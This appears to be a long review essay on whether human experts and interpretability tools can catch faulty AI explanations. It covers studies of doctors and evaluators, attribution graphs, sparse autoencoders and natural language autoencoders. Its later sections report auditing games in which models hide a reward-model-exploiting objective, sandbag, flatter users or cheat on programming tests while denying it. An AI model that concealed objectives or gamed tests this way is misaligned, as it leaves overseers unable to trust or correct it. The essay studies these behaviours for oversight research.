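The robot that gave reasons in English provides an indirect test. One program chose the robot's moves by comparing expected rewards. Another, trained to produce plausible remarks, wrote the reasons as if a person had made the moves and were thinking aloud. The remarks were easy to read but did not describe the calculation behind the moves. The students and the online workers both ranked this robot highest overall, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly.

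AI training therefore didn't lead the students to give lower ratings to reasons that only sounded like the robot's own. But nobody had told the students where the remarks came from, and they had to rate qualities such as friendliness and understandability, not faithfulness. Practitioners who work with language models every day might be more suspicious, especially in 2026, when the limits of written reasoning are better known.

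None of these studies compared how people with and without AI training check the same reasoning trace. The experiment in which participants judged which sentence of a trace led to another found no advantage for people with a STEM background, but it didn't record AI training. A direct comparison would need AI practitioners with verified experience, and a mix of sound and faulty traces so that people who distrust every trace wouldn't appear skilled. The two groups would also need similar knowledge of the subject. Otherwise, an AI engineer who had also worked on payments might find the fault in a payments trace just from knowing how payments work.

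## Does knowing the subject protect a reviewer from a wrong explanation?

Subject expertise clearly protects reviewers from wrong explanations in simple experiments. The protection is less consistent among professionals, especially when the AI system's answer looks right and only the reason for it is wrong. Expertise should help because it lets a reviewer check the explanation. For example, a payments engineer who reads that a batch entry point authorises every account can open the code and see that it authorises only the first, while someone who can't read code has to trust the explanation.

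### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Studies of expertise usually compare experts with non-experts, who may also differ in age, education or motivation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by testing the same 96 people on one subject they knew and one they didn't.

The participants, all native English speakers, judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the ordinary ones they had read since childhood, and half were from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each half, participants saw a standard image of each digit with its name. They then saw single digits, each with the network's reading and, as an explanation, the three training images the network treated as most similar. In each half, 12 readings were right and nine were wrong.

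| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings that people recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Perceived correctness of right readings, 1 to 5 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Perceived correctness of wrong readings, 1 to 5 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Time on right readings | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time on wrong readings | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

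The first two rows appear to leave out ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. If so, when people gave a wrong Kannada reading any other rating, they accepted it more than half the time.

People accepted more wrong readings of Kannada digits than of familiar ones, but they also rejected more of the right readings, so they weren't simply more trusting of the unfamiliar script. Pooling everyone's answers gives a sensitivity (d') of about 3.4 for familiar digits and 1.1 for Kannada. The criterion falls slightly, from about 1.0 to 0.7, so people were if anything a little readier to object to the Kannada readings. They struggled to tell a sloppy version of one Kannada digit from a different digit. They also spent no longer on the wrong Kannada readings than on the wrong familiar ones, so they didn't make up for their ignorance by looking harder.

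Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Eoin Kenny and colleagues that used only familiar digits but included people who saw no explanation. People who were shown similar images as an explanation still recognised the network's errors, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw no explanation did. An explanation can apparently make a mistake look more reasonable even to people who know the subject thoroughly.

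The choice of examples may be partly responsible. Suppose the network misreads an untidy 4 as a 9. The most similar nines in its training data will probably be untidy ones that look like fours, and the mistake seems natural beside them. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) instead showed people typical examples of the digit the network had named. Their 98 participants, all native English speakers, judged 36 readings of Kannada digits, half of them wrong.

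People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the most similar examples, and took about 13 seconds per reading instead of 16. They rated wrong readings as less correct (2.49 against 2.83), but both groups rated right readings about the same. They didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

Typical examples showed people what the digit normally looks like, which was part of the knowledge they lacked. But they arguably explain less well how the network reached its reading, because the method skips the images the network treated as closest. A reviewer who wants to catch errors might therefore need a different explanation of the same output than a researcher who wants to understand the network.

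Explaining the subject to reviewers in words may also help. Ford and Keane cite a study by Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns in which novices made lending decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less.

People can recognise a digit at a glance, but most professional judgements take longer and are more open to dispute. Expertise is also narrow. In another study that Ford and Keane cite, fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints but no better with upside-down faces. Likewise, a doctor who is an expert on the patient may be close to a novice at reading the scan.

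### Doctors and biased image tools

Two studies published in 2023, before language models were common in such research, tested doctors with advice about medical images. In the first, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. The participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states, and only some saw explanations with the predictions (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024).

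*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports a study in which researchers deliberately biased some of the AI predictions. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they used an ordinary model with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they used a biased model. Explanations did not offset that drop.

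This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that subject expertise will expose bad reasons, because the bad reasons were visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know without any AI training that low bone density doesn't cause respiratory failure. Perhaps they barely looked at the highlighting once they had a prediction, or perhaps they looked but didn't realize that highlighting on a bone meant the model was relying on it.

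*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors with different amounts of training in the task. The 223 participants, from the United States and Canada, were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays with little formal training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Everyone received the same expert-checked advice, but some doctors believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a radiologist.

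On the six X-rays in the analysis, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-specialists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not. The two effects differ by only about two points, and Gaube and colleagues report no test of that difference, so the results don't show that only non-specialists benefit. Radiologists also had less room to improve, reaching about 95% accuracy with arrows and advice labelled as AI.

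A bigger problem here is that every piece of advice was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted all eight suggestions without reading them would have scored 100%. The study shows that explanations can help doctors accept good advice, but not whether specialists would have resisted bad advice. Gaube and colleagues expect many participants would not have, because doctors in their earlier study with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong suggestions.

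For specialists, the prediction may matter much more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

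Other studies can't separate the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether treatment would control a patient's disease, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. The specialists' hit rate rose from 68% to 83% and the others' from 77% to 90%. The doctors saw the prediction and explanation together, so either could have produced the gains.

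### Clinicians and language models

A doctor can compare a language model's written reasons with medical knowledge more directly than a coloured patch. A study in *Nature Medicine* tested this with skin conditions. According to Digital Health Insights, the model's explanations often relied on unclear features of the skin but sounded plausible enough to convince people without clinical knowledge. Trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Clinical knowledge therefore offers real protection, but only if the clinician has formed a judgement of their own. The explanations did little to make the clinicians more accurate.

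In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how specialists respond to right and wrong reasons. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to each diagnose 20 real cases from a brief description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others saw output from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

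Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures for how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's give that conclusion less support than the headline result suggests. (For the list, a match means the first diagnosis on it.)

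| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often when shown step-by-step reasoning as when shown a single diagnosis. The reasoning appears to help people catch errors only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which seems to have drawn people towards its first entry.

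Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison drops the cases in which help made the most difference, so it remains unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps beyond making the advice more accurate.

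The second row of the table covers right answers with wrong explanations. With step-by-step reasoning, agreement was no lower when the explanation was wrong. In the other two formats, it was 9 to 13 points lower. Radiologists may have noticed the wrong explanations in those formats, or the cases may have been harder. GPT-4 probably explains hard cases worse, and radiologists are less likely to reach the diagnosis themselves in such cases.

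Nobody should expect a radiologist to reject a correct diagnosis because GPT-4 explained it badly, since the patient still gets the right treatment. But a hospital that records only the final diagnosis would have no record of the faulty reasoning, and might rely on the tool in a case where the same reasoning leads to a wrong diagnosis.

Greater specialisation didn't clearly change which format worked best. Step-by-step reasoning beat the list both for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, including those it was advising. Radiologists sometimes rejected a correct diagnosis. Rejecting a wrong one improves the result only if the radiologist then finds the right one.

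### Reasons to reject a proposal

Unlike most medical cases, a judgement about whether an idea is promising often has no right answer, so even an expert has little to check an explanation against. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied such judgements in a real competition. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, had to decide which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care would advance to the next round.

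The 228 evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community volunteers. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Lane and colleagues stress that the rationales are plausible justifications and don't describe how the model reached its recommendation.

Evaluators who had AI recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Adding a written rationale to the recommendation made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. On subjective criteria, which were harder to check, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

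The effects were similar for experts and volunteers. This is not strong evidence that subject expertise offers no protection, because the experts were not necessarily specialists in health care. The researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and a financial sponsor may know very little about clinics.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made evaluators more likely to follow them but did not improve the quality of their decisions. There were also signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

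The results changed between versions of the research. The 2025 analysis found that both kinds of AI help beat unaided evaluation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales did. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consultancy Okoone, describes that version in more detail, but it is a second-hand account and deserves some caution. It reports that a panel of four experts set the standard, and that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced, but also to let fewer weak ones through.

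If that account is right, the rationales mostly made evaluators stricter, much as AI advice in Benk and Miller's word puzzles shifted people's cutoff without improving their discernment. Whether this does harm depends on how bad it is to fund a weak project compared with losing a good one. "Good" here also means only that four people liked the proposal. Rejected proposals are rarely tested, so mistakes by the panel or the evaluators in rejecting them usually go undiscovered.

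### Checking a claim and checking a process

A reviewer who knows the subject can check a claim against the facts. A lawyer can look up a judgment that a model cites and see whether it supports the argument. But this doesn't show whether the model relied on the judgment or added the citation after settling on a conclusion. To check the process, the lawyer would have to find out what changed the model's output, which a law degree doesn't teach. Subject knowledge also doesn't help with claims about the AI system's own work, such as the payments agent's statement that it read every file.

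Jabbour and colleagues' result fits this distinction only if doctors needed a second step to see what was wrong with the highlighted bones. Any doctor would reject the claim that low bone density causes pneumonia, but the image only highlighted the bones. To see the problem, a doctor would have to suspect that the model had learned to treat thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of a particular disease. People who build models know this kind of shortcut well, but a doctor may know everything relevant about bones and lungs and never think of it.

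Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient over 80 and is right for 70 out of 100. A doctor who catches 60% of the wrong diagnoses corrects 18 and misses 12. The doctor also approves 70 correct diagnoses that the model reached for a bad reason, and no single case reveals the rule. If the hospital then admits more elderly patients with heart failure, so that only 40 in 100 have pneumonia, the doctor still catches 60% of the errors but now misses 24, an increase that someone who knew the rule could have predicted.

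Subject expertise can help a doctor discover that a model is relying on age, but the doctor has to compare cases rather than judge them one at a time. A comparison might show that the model gives every patient over 80 the same diagnosis. A more direct test is to change a patient's stated age, keep the symptoms and lungs the same, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A doctor will know which changes shouldn't affect the diagnosis, but running and interpreting the test requires some familiarity with models. If the model infers age from the bones in the X-ray, for example, changing the age in the notes will have no effect, and the doctor could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use age.

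Reviewers can ignore how a model reached its answer if they can check the whole claim with the resources their organisation will commit. A correct mathematical proof is correct whatever led the model to write it, and a payments engineer who has checked every line of a release doesn't need to know why the agent recommended it. But with 221 files to read, or a forecast that nobody can verify for years, the reviewer checks a part and trusts the model for the rest. How far that trust is justified depends on whether the model reached its answer in a way that will also work on the parts nobody checked.

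The evidence doesn't yet show how much each kind of expertise contributes. A cleaner experiment than Spitzer and colleagues' would give every reviewer the same correct answer, with a sound explanation for half the reviewers and a faulty one for the rest, and then ask whether they would rely on the system for the next case. The reviewers would need to include subject specialists, people with AI training and a few people with both.

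## What can specialists learn from a model's internal computation?

A radiologist or a payments engineer can check a model's claim, but usually not how the model arrived at it. Interpretability specialists can trace some of the steps behind a short answer and confirm them by changing the model's internal activity. Their tools have also helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model, although well-chosen prompts often work better.

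### From activations to features

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few simpler parts, called features:

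x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation at one position in the text, b is a fixed offset, and m is the number of features. Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, and each z is that feature's strength at this position. During training, the autoencoder learns directions that bring the sum close to x while almost all the strengths stay at zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) describes a public autoencoder for a very small language model that has 32,768 features and uses 16 of them at a time. The sum leaves about 12.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

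The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a specialist or a language model labels each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. If a feature is active on "Houston", "the Alamo" and "Lone Star State", "Texas" is a reasonable label. But the label is an interpretation of a sample of passages, and a short label can leave out detail.

### Tracing one answer

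In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified Texas first and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a calculation the model performs. This one replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features. The researchers kept the original attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much the explanation leaves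 out.

Next, the researchers drew an attribution graph for this prompt. Each active feature is a node, and each arrow shows how strongly a feature raises or lowers another feature or the answer. The researchers removed the nodes and arrows that made little difference, then grouped features with related meanings and similar roles. For example, they combined several Texas-related features, including one for law and government in Texas, into a single "Texas" group.

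In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital. "Texas" and this group together promote "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

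In the most convincing test, the researchers repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But their method still guaranteed some of the agreement inside the model, because it holds activity in the earlier layers at fixed values. They therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

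### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, with no task to check that judgement against. Their display for exploring the graphs takes some time to learn.

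Each graph explains one token of output, and an AI agent may write many thousands of tokens. For the payments release, a specialist might draw a graph for the agent's statement that it read every file. The graph could show which features made those words more likely, but the reviewer can check the statement faster with the action log. A graph would be more useful when no log could answer the reviewer's question, such as why the agent ignored a failed test.

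The arrows in a graph are also approximations. They estimate the effect of changing a feature by using the model's state before the change, and they assume that the same features stay active afterwards. In small public models, Li found that removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair of layers, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.74 on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

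The problem was smaller for gentler changes and for autoencoders that select features by a different rule, so these figures don't apply directly to Anthropic's graphs. Li also built a graph that updates the set of active features, which cut the median error to 0.12. But in a test on subject-verb agreement, this graph predicted changes in the model's output less accurately than the standard graph did, so a better account of the features doesn't necessarily help an overseer better predict what the model will do.

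### The auditing game

In the Dallas case, the specialists had a simple question and knew the possible answers, but an overseer may not know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied this harder task with an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and other teams try to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Marks and colleagues created it by first training the model on text that included fictional documents about research at Oxford. This research had supposedly found biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases.

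The model also began to exploit biases that the training had never rewarded. For example, the documents described a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model started adding such verses. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits. The researchers penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose this aim when asked.

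*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. People can therefore uncover a motive that a model has learned to conceal, at least when they know there may be something to find. The result alone doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools that had succeeded at this task in earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. An outside auditor often can't see a model's training data, and sometimes no particular documents caused the behaviour.

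The model's internal activity contained evidence of the objective. Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the objective, found a feature linked to the fictional biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 cases when the same questions appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

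In another example, the model listed some law schools and then changed the subject. In 42% of samples, it advised the user to call the emergency services about crimes, and in 56% it advised them to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. These tests are good evidence that the features influenced the behaviour. But the researchers had trained their transcoder on text that included the fictional documents, which may have made the features easier to find than they would be in an ordinary audit.

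A second game concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), five researchers formed the auditing team in the final round. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors couldn't identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone. Behavioural tests can therefore fail, which is the main reason to want tools for examining a model's internal computation.

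### Which tools help an auditor?

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so they could repeat the game with different tools. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to it.

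Every version of the agent could chat with the model, and most also had one extra tool. At the end, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor who reported ten suspicions would still have to find out which was true.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
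| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model must begin its response with given words | 51.6% |
| The auditor steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They worked well only when a helper model supplied many varied inputs. When the agent had to choose inputs itself, they helped no more than ordinary chat.

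Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

Tools for examining a model's internal computation did help in some cases. In one kind of model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

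The agents often had useful evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Features for the format of programming competitions were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

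An experienced specialist might have done better than the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. But people can also struggle to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. The data scientists who worked with SHAP charts mostly missed visible signs of faulty data.

Hidden behaviours that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting one changes a small and fairly interpretable part of the model. The benchmark therefore can't show how often any of these tools would catch a real problem.

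### Readings in plain language

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). Researchers put these activations into the oracle's prompt, in places where words would normally go, and add a question in English. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came next in the original text.

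An oracle gives its answers without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate that confidence. They tested the oracle on recovering a secret word that a model had learned in training but never produced in its output. The best method was to list possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This works for an auditor with a short list of candidates, but is much less useful if the auditor has no idea what to look for. Further training can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

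Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation h′ close to the original h, so it minimises the average of

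‖h − h′‖²

The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. If the description left out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate, but the formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another model, then discouraged it from drifting too far from that style.

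The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The researchers also repeated the auditing game with AI agents as auditors and no access to the training data. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and urges caution about the result. When auditors fail at least 85% of the time, an audit that finds nothing gives little reassurance. Occasional success would still help someone who can run many audits and check the leads.

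### False details and untestable claims

Plain-language descriptions of a model's internal computation often contain errors. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the model was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Such descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, so that one for a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to claims that appear only once.

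*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of verifiably false claims doesn't fall as these tools train. Some similar tools invent patients' names in medical summaries. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a training method that makes this much rarer, though it doesn't report eliminating false details altogether.

Being able to reconstruct an activation from a description is weak evidence that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started a verbaliser, the copy of the model that puts activations into words, on implausible statements. After training, a second copy could rebuild activations from those words nearly as accurately as from an ordinary verbaliser's, yet 99.3% of the verbaliser's statements were implausible. The two copies had in effect learned a private code that let false sentences carry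 the information needed to rebuild the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar warning from the researcher Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as confirmation that the process worked, not that the descriptions were good. Text can be enough to identify an activation without describing it well.

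Claims about what the model suspected or intended are harder to check than invented quotations, which readers can compare with the original text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its internal computation suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. The rate for real conversations was under 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making the test scenarios more realistic lowered the rate in tests.

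We would expect this pattern if the readings were right. However, the verbaliser is a copy of the model and might add its own judgement that a scenario looks artificial. The comparison can't fully separate these possibilities, so specialists need other evidence before relying on the exact percentages.

### Labels that fit only the examples

Feature labels have a different weakness. Passages in which a feature is active show what it responds to, but not what it misses. An overseer who uses a feature labelled "harmful request" as an alarm might find that it is active for only some harmful requests.

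Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features activate on similar text. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

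The failures weren't due to flaws in the new passages. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the failed passages they checked as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

About 6% of labels with a serious gap may sound acceptable, but this estimate is uncertain. Tian and colleagues excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled because they were too rare or needed more context than the short passages gave. Features were also less sensitive on average in larger autoencoders, which researchers often prefer because they describe activations more accurately.

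A specific feature can take over from a general one. For example, a "mathematics" feature may be inactive on an algebra problem because an "algebra" feature is active instead. A specialist who knows this can look for cases the general feature misses. Someone who sees only the label "mathematics" would probably conclude that the model wasn't treating the problem as mathematics.

### When specialists disagree

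Specialists can study the same mechanism and reach conflicting conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that did so. Both looked credible until a third study found that each was partly right, and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. A hospital or regulator with only one of the first two studies would have seen no sign of a problem.

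Small decisions by researchers can change what they find inside a model. For example, one way to measure an internal component's importance is to run the model on an altered prompt, restore that component's activity from the original prompt, and see how far the original answer recovers. The ranking of components may depend on how the researchers altered the prompt or measured the recovery. Lan and colleagues also cite work arguing that several mechanisms may match the same behaviour equally well.

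Causal claims depend on assumptions as well as experiments. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento", which suggests that the model normally uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. This conclusion assumes that the swap changed only the model's representation of the state and didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. That may well be true here, but the swap alone doesn't prove it.

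Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims and test at least one. They describe a case in which changing activations along the expected direction altered a model's behaviour as predicted, which on its own would have looked like proof, but changing them along a different direction had the same effect.

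Lin and Liu also examined ten prominent papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Instead of arguing that the assumptions held, eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as how well a proposed mechanism reproduced the model's behaviour. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is. Two people later classified 30 papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). Their disagreement suggests that readers can't easily tell what a causal claim depends on.

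### Checking a reading

Specialists can best answer these objections by testing an account's predictions. If the account of the Dallas prompt is right, the same swap should work for cities that the researchers didn't use to develop it. Specialists can write down the expected answers before running the test. They can also change an equal number of unrelated features to see whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. An account that passes deserves more confidence than one that only sounds plausible, even if some of its assumptions remain untested.

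These tests can also show how incomplete a reading is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the carrot rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making matching changes, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. This changed the model's rhyme as intended only about half the time. The description evidently contained some information about the planned rhyme, but not enough to control it reliably.

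Predictions on new inputs offer a more general check. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores an interpretability tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with the tool than without it. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar prediction task for people.

Such checks work best when somebody already has a suspicion to test. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied image classifiers they had trained to rely on spurious cues, signals that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. They tested three kinds of explanation, including maps of the image areas that mattered most. The explanations were ineffective at revealing cues the user didn't already know about, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a spurious cue that the model didn't use.

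Those explanations were simpler than today's tools. The audits that uncovered hostility to AI regulation show that features can sometimes suggest a problem the auditor hadn't thought of. But the agent that overlooked cheating despite relevant features had much the same difficulty as the users in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

### Can non-specialists use these tools?

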